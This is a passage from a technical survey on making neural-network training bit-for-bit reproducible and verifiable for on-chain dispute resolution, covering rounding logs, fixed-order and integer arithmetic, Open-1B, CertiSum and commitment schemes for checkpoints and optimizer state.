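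The method made all pairs of the three GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) agree exactly, both for the full training of ResNet-50 and for the fine-tuning of GPT-2. Rounding to FP32 without the log did not. The results for one step were:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or disk writes | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Challenger's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
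| Compressed log | 91 to 96 MB | 18 to 20 MB |
| Corrections by the challenger | about 25 | about 21 |

The trainer therefore takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the challenger 1.3 to 1.7 times. The true slowdown is probably larger. The baseline leaves out only the rounding and the disk writes, so it probably already includes the FP64 arithmetic, which is very slow on these GPUs. That would explain why the GPT-2 step took as long as eight seconds. The step covered 512 tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10^11 operations by the rule of thumb used earlier for on-chain training, and all three GPUs can do more than ten trillion FP32 operations per second.

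Storage is the main limitation that Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. They pack five log entries into each byte, since five three-way choices have 243 combinations and a byte has 256 values. The log is still large. ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 64, or about 78,000 steps, so its logs would fill roughly 7.5 terabytes. GPT-2 needs about 40 kilobytes of log per token. At that rate a step of 4.7 million tokens, the size Open-1B used for most of its run, would produce about 185 gigabytes. (Arun and colleagues criticise the size of the GPT-2 logs too, but attribute them to the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The model tested was the one with 117 million.)

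The challenger used at most 9 in every 100 million log entries, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones those will be, because that depends on the challenger's GPU. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded to 26 or 27 bits instead of 32, the challenger needed no corrections in their tests. The log is still necessary, because a number can land close to a rounding midpoint.

The log also gives the trainer some choice over the result. If a number lies close to a midpoint on the challenger's GPU, the challenger will accept rounding in either direction. A trainer who knows which GPU the challenger will use can find n such numbers, try up to 2^n models, and keep the one it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that a trainer could insert a chosen backdoor this way, because every one of these models comes from the declared data and program. They also found that the weights of models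 trained on different GPUs were 1.1 apart on average, while those of models trained with different data orders were 133 apart.

That comparison is only partly reassuring because it measures accidental differences, not deliberate ones. The published correction rule also doesn't check that the challenger's own number is near a midpoint. It only compares the challenger's rounding direction with the log, so a dishonest trainer could push almost any number to the neighbouring FP32 value. A challenger can prevent this by rejecting corrections to numbers that aren't close to a midpoint, and any contract that relies on rounding logs should require that check. Fixing the order of operations avoids the problem because each operation then has only one acceptable result.

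### Imitating the trainer's GPU

Trainers could also keep their fast, ordinary software if a challenger could reproduce what their GPUs do. Badash and colleagues used their tests of tensor cores to build a CPU simulator. It matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random 16 by 16 matrix products, for three GPU generations and three number formats. Yang and colleagues worked out the order in which the cuBLAS library adds numbers and wrote kernels that match its output exactly on three recent NVIDIA GPUs.

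The simulator currently reproduces only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues leave its use in a whole model to future work. The challenger also has to know which GPU the trainer used. The simulator is slow, but this matters less if the challenger only has to check a few disputed operations instead of repeating a long run.

### Open-1B

The largest test of the fixed-order approach is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. Donaghy and colleagues designed it so that repeating a single step on one NVIDIA GPU, an x86 or ARM processor, or an Apple chip gives the same bits, and anyone can take part in a public audit of the run. Much of its arithmetic uses 8-bit integers.

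The data order had to be independent of the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues define the training data as one long sequence of windows of 4,097 tokens each. Three random generators determine the sequence: one picks the source of the next document (web pages, code, mathematics and so on), one shuffles the files within each source, and one shuffles the documents within each file. Their seeds depend only on fixed facts about the run, such as the global seed (42) and the name of the source. In a cluster of R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. Window 1,000 would go to GPU 40 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 0 in a cluster of eight, but its contents would be the same. A small record of the position in each source lets a run resume, or a challenger start, at any checkpoint.

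Next come the gradients, which the cluster adds up at three levels. Each GPU sums over its own microbatches, of which there were six in the main part of the run. The eight GPUs in a machine then exchange their pieces and add them in order of GPU number. Finally the six machines combine their totals in pairs:

((g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3)) + (g4 + g5).

Donaghy and colleagues found that NVIDIA's standard method for the middle level matched a single-device sum to about one part in 10^11, but not bit for bit.

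A challenger with one device processes the same 48 shares of the batch one at a time. When machine 1's total is ready, the challenger adds it to machine 0's. It then combines the totals for machines 2 and 3, adds the result to the first pair's, and continues in the same way. Because it combines subtotals as it goes, the number of gradients it has to store grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines.

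The grouping still depends on the original cluster, however. With 24 GPUs, each would sum twelve microbatches, and the additions would happen in a different order. A replay therefore has to follow the layout of the original run, and the declared task should include that layout along with the seed and the data order. Rhyner and colleagues note that Open-1B's developers claim the result holds for any number of devices but report no replay on a different number. The developers' evidence comes from the run itself, which stopped and restarted from a checkpoint several times. They validated each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps.

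RepOps is proprietary. If a contract relied on it, the correct result of each operation would be whatever Gensyn's library computes, so the declared task would also have to specify the exact version.

### What reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared Open-1B's training speed with that of the same architecture in ordinary PyTorch using BF16, a common 16-bit format. The table gives speeds without hashing, in thousands of tokens per second.

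| Machines (8 GPUs each) | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 |

On one machine, reproducible BF16 training was 12 times slower than PyTorch, far from the 67% that Arun and colleagues measured for Llama-1B in FP32. The hardware and models differ, but the main reason is probably that the FP32 comparison left out the tensor cores. Integer arithmetic reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times, because tensor cores can add integers without rounding.

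Gensyn's summary says that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch, which is the figure for six machines. The gap is smaller with six machines than with fewer, mostly because PyTorch slows down as its GPUs spend more time waiting for the fairly slow network between machines. The reproducible method of adding gradients across machines takes 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's with two machines and 3.5 times as long with six.

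Hashing slows training further. After every step, Open-1B's trainer hashed the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients, which took about six seconds regardless of the number of machines. That was 5% of the time on one machine and 21% on six, where each step is much shorter. With hashing, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The run needed 27.8 days of computing, and PyTorch would have needed about four. The hashes aren't necessary for getting the same bits, but without them a challenger would have nothing to compare at intermediate steps. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPU instead of copying everything to the CPU first.

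Donaghy and colleagues say the slowdown was one reason they trained their model on a tenth as many tokens as were used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size that scores better on most of the benchmarks they ran.

### Sums that come out the same in any order

CertiSum, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and NVIDIA, suggests that the overhead could be far lower. It relies on the fact that the order of additions matters only if one of them rounds. It uses MXFP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale, which is a power of two. Within a block, each number is a whole multiple of half the scale, up to 12 times that unit. Measured in these units, the product of two numbers is a whole number no larger than 144. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2^24, about 16.8 million. If all the blocks have the same scale, a sum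 of 4,096 products can't exceed 589,824, so nothing rounds and every order gives the same answer.

Blocks with very different scales can break this, because the numbers in the larger blocks become huge when measured in the smallest unit. CertiSum therefore checks each sum by multiplying the total size of one row's entries by the largest entry of the other row, which gives an upper limit for the sum. If the limit is below 2^24, the GPU's normal result is exact and CertiSum keeps it. Otherwise, it tries tighter limits and, if those also fail, recomputes the sum with a wider accumulator.

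Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, and the weights and optimizer state matched bit for bit between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. They also matched when the number of GPUs and the division of work changed during the run, which Open-1B's fixed order doesn't allow. Steps took 12 to 60% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training with large inputs, and up to 77% longer with smaller ones. With large inputs, CertiSum was still faster than normal BF16 training.

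The tests used at most four GPUs, and training steps were 16 to 22% slower on source code than on web text. Both GPU models also support the 4-bit format directly. An older chip could produce the same bits, because an exact sum rounded once at the end has only one correct result, but it would take longer, which could matter to a challenger with a deadline.

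## Training in fixed-point and integer arithmetic

Integer addition is exact, so a long sum of integers comes out the same in any order. A trainer who does the long sums in integers doesn't need to fix the order of additions or keep a rounding log. Ethereum contracts also compute only in integers. However, training involves numbers of very different sizes, from weights and activations near 1 to gradients of a millionth or less, and it is hard to fit them all into an integer format with a limited number of bits.

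### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point number is an integer n that stands for the value n × 2^-f, where f, the number of fractional bits, is the same for every number in the format. With f = 4, the integer 24 stands for 1.5 and −8 stands for −0.5. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so this format covers −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625.

To add two fixed-point numbers with f fractional bits each, a program adds their integers. Their product has 2f fractional bits, so the program shifts it right by f bits, which drops the lowest bits. This shift is the only step that rounds, and in a sum of products it should come after all the additions. Suppose two GPUs each have a subtotal of 3, and the shift halves a number and rounds down. If each GPU shifts first, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If they add first, the total is 6 / 2 = 3.

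Sums can also exceed the largest integer the format can hold. Most processors then wrap around, so that in 8 bits 100 + 100 gives −56. Some instructions saturate instead, which means they stop at 127. Only wraparound keeps the sum independent of order:

| | (100 + 100) − 100 | 100 + (100 − 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Wraparound | −56 − 100 = −156, which wraps to 100 | 100 |
| Saturation | 127 − 100 = 27 | 100 |

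Wraparound addition of 8-bit integers is arithmetic modulo 2^8, so it gives the true total whenever that total fits in the format, even if intermediate sums overflow. A program can still saturate safely if it does so once, after the sum is complete.

Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, checked the wraparound property on 200,000 test cases that deliberately included overflows. He also warns that removing floating point is neither necessary nor sufficient for identical bits. The program also has to fix the integer widths, overflow behavior, rounding rule and order of execution. Rounding, for example, can differ between operations: shifting −3 right by one bit gives −2, but dividing −3 by 2 in C gives −1. Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts, aborts on overflow by default, so a referee contract would have to imitate the trainer's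 32-bit wraparound explicitly.

### One gradient step with two weights

This example uses a model that predicts y = w1·x1 + w2·x2. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input. The calculations below use the 8-bit format with f = 4, a wider accumulator for sums, and a learning rate of 1/4.

| Quantity | Value | Integer |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2 | 1.5, −0.5 | 24, −8 |
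| x1, x2 | 2, 0.25 | 32, 4 |
| Target | 2.5 | 40 |

The forward pass gives 24 × 32 + (−8) × 4 = 736. Shifting right by four bits gives 46, which stands for 2.875, so the error is 46 − 40 = 6, or 0.375. The gradients are 6 × 32 = 192 and 6 × 4 = 24, each with eight fractional bits. The learning rate adds two more bits of shift, so the program divides each gradient by 64:

w1: 192 / 64 = 3, and 24 − 3 = 21, which stands for 1.3125

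w2: 24 / 64 = 0.375, which rounds to 0, so w2 stays at −8

In exact arithmetic, w2 would move to about −0.523. With the same gradient at every step, it would move a full unit about every three steps, but in this format it never moves.

Overflow causes a different problem because it can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose x1 is 6 and the target is −1. The prediction should be 8.875, or 142 as an integer, but the format's largest value is 127, so 142 wraps to −114. The program then calculates an error of −6.125 instead of 9.875, and its update raises a prediction that was already too high. An honest challenger would also get −6.125, so no check of the arithmetic would catch this harmful update. Clipping the prediction to 127 would at least keep the update in the right direction.

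### A full training step in INT8

In *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) trained image classifiers without floating point in the forward pass, the backward pass or the weight update. They stored each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) as 8-bit integers C, called mantissas, and one shared exponent e, so that each entry represents C × 2^e. The exponent sets the scale, as f does in fixed point, but it can differ between tensors and change from step to step.

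A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator. The result's exponent is the sum of the input and weight exponents. A product of two mantissas is at most 127 × 127 = 16,129, so the accumulator can always hold the sum of about 133,000 products. A weight's gradient in an early layer of an image model can exceed that limit. For example, 256 images with 56 × 56 positions each give about 800,000 products. Some sums may therefore need splitting or a wider accumulator. If a sum overflows and wraps around, every machine still gets the same result.

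The layer then shifts the sums back to 8 bits. It finds the largest absolute value in the tensor, picks the smallest shift that brings it down to 127 or less, and adds the shift to the exponent. If the sums are 9,000, −2,500 and 40, the shift is 7 bits, which divides them by 128 and leaves about 70, −20 and 0.3 before rounding.

The other operations work as follows:

- To add two tensors with different exponents, the program shifts the mantissas with the larger exponent to the left, which is exact. If the exponents are too far apart, it shifts the other tensor right and rounds.
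- To divide by a constant, it multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal and shifts. Dividing by 3 means multiplying by 357,913,941 and shifting right by 30 bits.
- GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, comes from a table. There are 256 possible mantissas and about 30 exponents in practice, so the table needs 7,680 one-byte entries, and a second table of the same size holds the derivative.
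- Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The program subtracts the largest score from all of them, looks up the exponentials in a table, adds them, and computes the reciprocal of the total with one integer division per row.
- Normalisation layers need a square root, which the program finds with Newton's method in integers.

The backward pass starts from the softmax probabilities minus the correct answer, which are already integers, and reuses the same operations.

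Shalby and colleagues update the weights using gradient descent with momentum, the running total of past gradients from the earlier one-weight example. The factor of 0.9 that shrinks this total at each step becomes 230/256 in integers. They also precompute the learning rate for every step as an integer and a shift.

One exponent per tensor is too coarse for the momentum. Suppose the largest gradient is 1.0 in one output channel of a layer and 0.005 in another. With a shared exponent, one unit is 1/64, so every gradient in the second channel is less than a third of a unit and mostly rounds to zero. With an exponent for each channel, the largest gradient in the second channel is about 80 units, and the extra storage is less than 0.1%. In the ablation tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, per-channel exponents raised accuracy by 0.9 points on ResNet-18, 2.2 on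 MobileNetV2 and 2.7 on a small vision transformer, which classifies images with the same kind of network that language models use.

This work aims to save memory, not to verify training. Storing every tensor in INT8 cuts training memory to about a quarter. Every run used a single NVIDIA A100, so the experiments don't test whether other hardware gives the same bits. A declared task that used this method would have to specify several details. The paper gives an exact formula for the shift and a quicker one based on counting bits, which give 7 and 8 respectively when the largest value is 9,000. The shift also depends on the largest value in the whole tensor, so splitting a batch differently can change it. Karim found this dependence in his own system and limits his claim to a fixed batching schedule.

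The commitment should also cover the tables, the learning-rate schedule and the converted images, because the trainer would probably prepare them in floating point. *Sable* (2026), a scheme for proving the output of language models, similarly uses one commitment to fix the model's weights and a separate hash to fix every other constant, including the shifts and table contents.

### Rounding at random, with a committed seed

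Small updates that always round to zero would stall training, so Shalby and colleagues round at random. To shift a number x right by S bits, they draw a random integer U between 0 and 2^S − 1 and compute

floor((x + U) / 2^S).

In the two-weight example, x is 24 and S is 6. The result is 1 when U is at least 40, which happens in 24 of the 64 cases, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.375, exactly the update that ordinary rounding lost. ResNet-18 reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random rounding and 89.3% with deterministic rounding.

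Random rounding can still be checked if others can reproduce the trainer's random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues point out that it is incompatible with bitwise reproducibility unless the numbers come from a counter-based generator like the one in RepOps. With a committed seed, anyone can compute the random number for weight w2 at step 1. If it is 45, then (24 + 45) / 64 rounds down to 1, and both the trainer and the challenger move the weight to −9. A referee needs only the seed and the position to check that rounding. As with any other randomness in training, the trainer shouldn't choose the seed.

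Shalby and colleagues use a different kind of random number generator, which updates a running state for each tensor. A challenger would have to assign its numbers to tensors in the same order as the trainer, so a verifiable version should replace it. They estimate that generating the random numbers takes well under 1% of the computation used for the arithmetic. That is plausible for the long sums in large layers, but not for the nine-term sums in MobileNetV2.

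### How accurate the models are

The table shows test accuracy in percent. ImageNet is a much harder set of photographs than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes.

| Model and dataset | FP32 | Integers only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 94.7 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
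| ViT-Ti (small vision transformer), CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B (larger), fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 96.1 |

The FP32 figures come from earlier papers and public code, so a gap of a few tenths of a point means little. On the ResNets, integer training is about as accurate as floating point. It does worse on the transformers, which are the models most like language models. The fine-tuned ViT-B has an error rate of 3.9%, against 0.9% for its FP32 counterpart.

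The loss comes from repeatedly converting the linear layers' inputs, weights and outputs to 8 bits through the network, not from softmax, GELU or normalisation. ViT-B lost 3.2 points when only its linear layers used INT8, and no more when everything else used integers as well.

Integers of any width add exactly, so a blockchain scheme could use formats wider than INT8. These might recover some of that loss, since narrower formats did much worse in the same experiments (ResNet-18 fell to 91.8% with 6 bits and 70.5% with 4). But wider formats would be slow on current GPUs, because NVIDIA's tensor cores accept 8-bit integers but not 16-bit ones.

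### What earlier systems left in floating point

Shalby and colleagues review attempts to remove floating point from training. WAGE (2018) reduced weights, activations, gradients and errors to small integers, but replaced batch normalisation with constant scaling to avoid floating-point operations. SWALP (2019) kept a floating-point running average of the weights. NITI (2022) did the forward pass, backward pass and weight update in integers, but had no momentum or learning-rate schedule. It gave each layer a single exponent, so channels with small gradients lost their updates. In practice it scaled only to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

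Ghaffari, Tahaei and colleagues (2022) matched floating-point accuracy on larger models in *Is Integer Arithmetic Enough for Deep Learning Training?* Their method finds the largest exponent in a tensor, shifts every number's significand to match it, and rounds the result at random to 7 bits and a sign. After multiplying in integers, it converts the result back to floating point for the next layer. They proved that random rounding leaves the gradient correct on average, so the usual analysis of gradient descent still applies, with some extra noise. However, Shalby and colleagues note that the code also keeps master weights in FP32 and computes the softmax in floating point for vision transformers.

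Reproducibility depends on which floating-point operations remain. Converting individual numbers between integers and floating point is reproducible once the rounding rule is fixed, because each conversion has a single correct answer. A floating-point softmax may not be reproducible, because it adds many numbers and uses an exponential function that varies between maths libraries.

### opML's choice and Gensyn's objection

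opML, the on-chain system of Conway and colleagues, relies on two techniques to get the same result everywhere. One is fixed-point arithmetic, for which they expect a minimal loss of accuracy. The other is software floating point, a library that carries out floating-point operations using integer instructions. Its results don't depend on the chip, but it is slow and doesn't make addition independent of order. It therefore suits operations on single numbers better than long sums.

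Their system runs trained models, which a script converts from ordinary frameworks. They argue that it could also handle training, since each step is a deterministic update and the backward pass is a computation graph like the forward pass, but they report no experiment on this.

Gensyn argues in *Verde Verification System In Production* that fixed-point methods don't extend to training because they can represent too narrow a range of values. The figures below for the two 16-bit formats come from *pychop* (Carson and Chen, 2026), a paper on software that imitates low-precision formats.

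| Format | Smallest positive value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit fixed point, f = 16 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 3.3 × 10^4 |
| FP16, at full precision | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 6.6 × 10^4 |
| BF16, at full precision | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

Fixed point with 32 bits covers about the same range as FP16, and people train models in FP16 by scaling the gradients up and keeping some sums in FP32. But FP16 keeps 11 significant bits over that whole range, while a fixed-point number near the bottom of the range has only one. Adam makes this worse because it keeps an average of squared gradients for each weight. A gradient of 10^-5 squares to 10^-10, which needs about 34 fractional bits to avoid rounding to zero.

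The objection that training values span too wide a range holds for a single shared scale, but results from 2026 show that it doesn't hold when each tensor, channel or block has its own exponent. Shalby and colleagues trained on ImageNet with only 8 bits per number. Rhyner and colleagues' CertiSum run used 4-bit numbers with block scales, and 99.2% of its matrix outputs on web text needed at most 24 bits to be summed exactly in any order. Values did range widely in attention and in the weight gradients, where CertiSum's quick check rarely succeeds. CertiSum sends that work to slower exact routines, which handle 46 to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a step.

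Adam is still difficult to run in integer arithmetic. Shalby and colleagues don't support it yet because it needs integer square roots, integer divisions and careful tracking of exponents. A possible alternative is Lion, an optimizer that keeps only a momentum and changes every weight by a similar amount. According to the survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the QFT system uses Lion for this reason and stores the entire optimizer state in integers.

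### Open-1B's 8-bit pretraining

Gensyn later used integers for most of the heavy arithmetic in Open-1B. Each linear layer in the transformer blocks rounds its weights and inputs to 8 bits and adds the products in 32-bit integers, in both the forward and the backward pass. Since rounding has no useful derivative, the backward pass ignores it. To keep a few very large gradients from using up the 8-bit range, the program mixes the numbers before rounding with a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, which spreads each large value over many entries. This cut the error in the weight gradients from about 5% to about 1%.

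The rest of Open-1B stays in floating point. The stored weights, the embeddings and the final output layer are in BF16, and normalisation, the loss and the Adam state are in FP32. RepOps makes these parts reproducible. In the backward pass of attention, one gradient is summed in 64-bit fixed point so that the order of addition doesn't change the result.

Donaghy and colleagues had two failures caused by the 8-bit arithmetic. In the first, the gradient of one group of attention weights rounded to zero, as in the two-weight example. The scale of a nearby normalisation layer kept growing to compensate, and from about 116 billion tokens the overall gradient slowly increased. They added a scale factor to the gradient computation and removed the adjustable scale from that layer.

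The second failure came from the step size, the width of one unit of the 8-bit grid. The model learned this width for each channel during training, an established technique for fine-tuning. After about 2,000 training steps, the gradient in the first block grew beyond 1,000. Adam caused this by making updates of similar size even when gradients are tiny, so small, consistent gradients steadily increased the step size. If a channel's weights are around 0.016 and its step size drifts to 0.05, nearly all those weights round to zero. The rounding errors then feed back into the gradients and make the problem worse.

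Their solution is to recompute the step from the weights after every update:

step = 2 × (average size of the weights) / √127.

For weights that average 0.016, this gives a quantization step of about 0.0028 and a range of ±0.36. It adds about 2% to the time per training step, while turning off the 8-bit arithmetic would have added about 70%.

The 8-bit arithmetic also made the model worse. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture in ordinary PyTorch with BF16, using the same data in the same order. After 400 billion tokens, the 8-bit model's loss was about 0.2 nats higher (a nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms), which means it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by the same 0.2 between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens, so the 8-bit format raised the loss by about as much as training on eight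 times as much data lowered it.

Open-1B used 8 bits for speed, since RepOps can also reproduce BF16. On six machines, reproducible BF16 would have processed about 240 billion tokens in the time Open-1B took to process 400 billion. But Open-1B's held-out loss improved by only 0.03 between 250 and 400 billion tokens. If most of the gap had already appeared by 250 billion tokens, the slower BF16 run would have produced a better model for the same GPU time.

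### Exact-integer inference

Running a trained model is easier than training one because it needs no gradients or optimizer, and integer-only versions of large language models now exist. Karim's open-source program tritify ran GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, entirely in integers. Three machines, none of which could hold the whole model in memory, together produced the same seven-token answer as a single machine, with matching hashes after each of the 46 layers. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave identical output on an ARM and an x86 processor.

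Karim kept far more precision than Shalby and colleagues. His weights have about 19 bits, and numbers passing between operations have up to 29, including the sign. Compared with the floating-point versions, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked the same next token at 509 of 512 positions, and GLM-4.5-Air's median internal state was almost identical over the first 16 layers. By contrast, when Shalby and colleagues converted ViT-B to INT8 without fine-tuning, its internal state halfway through the network had almost nothing in common with the original's. The extra precision makes computation slow. The GLM-4.5-Air answer took more than ten minutes, and Karim claims no speed advantage over floating point.

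*Sable* defines Qwen2.5-32B entirely in integer arithmetic because cryptographic proofs work most naturally on integers. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) reports that an integer-only Llama-3.1-8B with mostly 8-bit numbers reached a perplexity of 7.58 on a standard text benchmark, within 0.035 of the FP16 version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Just replacing softmax and the other curved functions with integer approximations made the calculation break down, but using 16-bit inputs for softmax and normalisation fixed the problem.

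### Language models trained wholly in integers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have pretrained a language model entirely in integers. Shalby and colleagues list it as a next step. The forward pass is only a third of the arithmetic in a training step, by the rule of thumb used earlier for GPT-2, so the inference results cover the easier part. Open-1B is the closest completed run, but its stored weights and optimizer use floating point.

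An optimistic scheme may need integers only for the long sums and can keep the optimizer in FP32. Adam updates each weight separately with a few additions, multiplications and divisions and a square root, and the IEEE 754 standard allows only one correctly rounded result for each of these. The updates are therefore reproducible if the task fixes the order of operations and rules out fused instructions. This is close to opML's combination of fixed point and software floating point. A referee contract checking one weight's Adam update would emulate about a dozen FP32 operations in software, probably for a few thousand gas.

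## Committing to a training run: checkpoints, hashes and data availability

Reproducible arithmetic gives a declared run exactly one correct result, but the trainer could still change the declaration. When challenged, it could claim that it had used a different seed or that the disputed documents were never in the dataset. The trainer therefore has to post hashes of the task before the run, of the training states during it, and of the final weights.

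### Before the run

In the OVIG system of Su and colleagues, the customer posts Merkle roots for the initial model and the dataset, and posts the rest of the task in full.

| Item | Posted as | What a trainer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Merkle root | Start from a model already trained on other data |
| Dataset | Merkle root | Add or remove examples afterwards |
| Seeds and batch order | Full text | Try many and keep the model it likes best |
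| Optimizer, schedule, number of steps | Full text | Stop early |
| Numerical settings | Full text | Blame any difference on rounding |

If each example is a leaf of the dataset's Merkle tree, a checker can verify one batch without the rest of the dataset. Each example's proof is only 960 bytes in a dataset of a billion examples.

The task also has to specify the exact program. Liu and Sharma's Witnesses system hashes the compiled code of the training step together with the initial weights and optimizer state. It also requires the code to be short, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a manifest that ties the dataset's root to its sources, a hash of the preprocessing code and the rules for which data are eligible.

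### Linking one interval to the next

The trainer saves and hashes the training state at intervals. The hash must cover the optimizer state, and each interval must start from the state where the previous one ended. If either condition fails, the trainer can cheat even when all the arithmetic within the intervals is correct.

After one step, the earlier one-weight model had a weight of 0.935 and a running total of 0.65. If the next gradient is 0.2, the total becomes 0.785 and the weight 0.8565. But if the commitment covers only the weight, the trainer could start the next interval with a total of −5 instead, which would make the total −4.3 and the weight 1.365. A challenger who re-runs the interval from the trainer's saved state will also get 1.365, so the re-run won't reveal the altered total.

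The planted total also keeps changing the weight in later steps. Lowering the total by M eventually raises the weight by 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) × M = 0.9M, ignoring any change in the gradients. By choosing M separately for each weight, a trainer could move the model almost anywhere. Liu and Sharma's security proof lists swapping the optimizer state as one of only three ways to get an invalid update into their record. Their system fingerprints the optimizer state before and after every step and checks that each step begins with the state the previous one produced.

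*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a "glue-ing" attack on the second condition. The trainer does two runs, A and B, and reports the first checkpoints of A followed by the last checkpoints of B. The final model comes from B, whose early training could have used any data. If the intervals share their endpoints, anyone who re-runs the interval joining A to B will notice that it is false. But if each interval has its own start and end, the trainer can leave out the join and report only genuine intervals.

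SciCheck's protocol doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, a weakness Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest checking that the weights at the end of each segment match those at the start of the next, which requires only the hashes. That would stop glue-ing but not the optimizer attack, because SciCheck's record of the end of a segment contains only the weights. It should also include the optimizer state.

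### Verde's format: a tree over every operation

Hash trees for checking a training run go back at least to *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). The simplest version hashes the saved state. In Verde, Arun and colleagues instead build each checkpoint's tree from the operations of the training step that led to it. For a model with a single weight matrix W, trained with momentum m, a step might have eight operations:

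| Operation | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Load the weights | | W |
| Load the momentum | | m |
| Load the batch | | x, y |
| Predict | W, x | p |
| Compute the error | p, y | e |
| Compute the gradient | e, x | g |
| Update the momentum | m, g | m′ |
| Update the weights | W, m′ | W′ |

For each operation, the trainer writes a record that lists the operation's name, the other records it connects to, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hashes of these records are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the tree's root is the checkpoint's commitment. The parties have to agree on the order of the records, because another order would give a different root.

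This root commits the trainer to the new state (W′ and m′) and to every intermediate result. In a dispute over the step, the trainer has to produce records that hash to the root it already posted, so it can't change its account of the computation. A user who has only the final weights can't recompute the root, so the trainer should also post an ordinary hash of those weights.

Arun and colleagues timed the hashing of the weights and Adam state in FP32 on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. It took about 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B and 15 seconds for Llama-8B. At that speed, hashing Llama-8B after each of 10,000 steps would take 42 hours, so they hash only some of the steps.

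Those times don't cover the whole operation tree. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the tree needs hashes of the old state (96 gigabytes), the gradients (32 gigabytes) and the new state (96 gigabytes). At the measured speed, hashing these would take about 35 seconds per checkpoint, plus the time for the activations, which grow with the batch size. A hundred checkpoints would still need only about an hour of hashing.

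### OVIG's format: only the ends of long intervals

Su and colleagues divide a run of N steps into intervals of s steps and keep only the states at the ends of the intervals. They store these states in one ordered list, where the end of one interval and the start of the next are the same entry. The first entry must match the declared initial model, and the last must match the returned one. If the provider trains only part of the model, the other weights must stay unchanged. After training, the provider posts the Merkle root of the list and the root of the final model. The chain draws the intervals to audit only after both roots are posted.

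One estimate covers a million steps that train 24.9 million of a model's weights. Saving every state would take 90.6 TiB, while saving one state in every 2,000 takes 46.5 GiB. If the committee audits 5% of the intervals, saving fewer states also cuts each member's download from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB. The on-chain part of the audit uses about 800,000 gas on a layer-2 test network, however long the intervals are.

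These savings depend on training few weights and on using an optimizer that keeps no state between steps. Adam would triple the storage to about 139 GiB. For a full model of 8 billion parameters, the 501 saved states would take 48 terabytes.

The root also doesn't record what happened inside an interval, so a checker has to repeat all 2,000 steps and, if the result is wrong, can't tell from the commitment which step went wrong. This is acceptable in OVIG, where a committee votes on whole intervals within a numerical tolerance. A contract that can run only one small operation needs finer records, like those in Verde.

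### How many checkpoints to keep

Verde doesn't need a saved state for every step either. The trainer keeps N checkpoints, and if a dispute falls between two of them, both sides re-run that stretch and make N finer checkpoints within it, repeating this until they reach a single step. The re-runs add up to a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + ... = 1/(N − 1) of the original training. For an 8-billion-parameter model in FP32:

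| Checkpoints | Weights only | Weights and Adam state | Training repeated in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 640 GB | 1.92 TB | 5.3% |
| 100 | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB | 1.0% |

Arun and colleagues give storage only for the weights, but a trainer can't restart from the weights alone, so the larger figures apply. In a 28-day run, the re-runs would take a day and a half with 20 checkpoints and about seven hours with 100. Another 7.7 terabytes of disk space is probably worth buying if there is a deadline.

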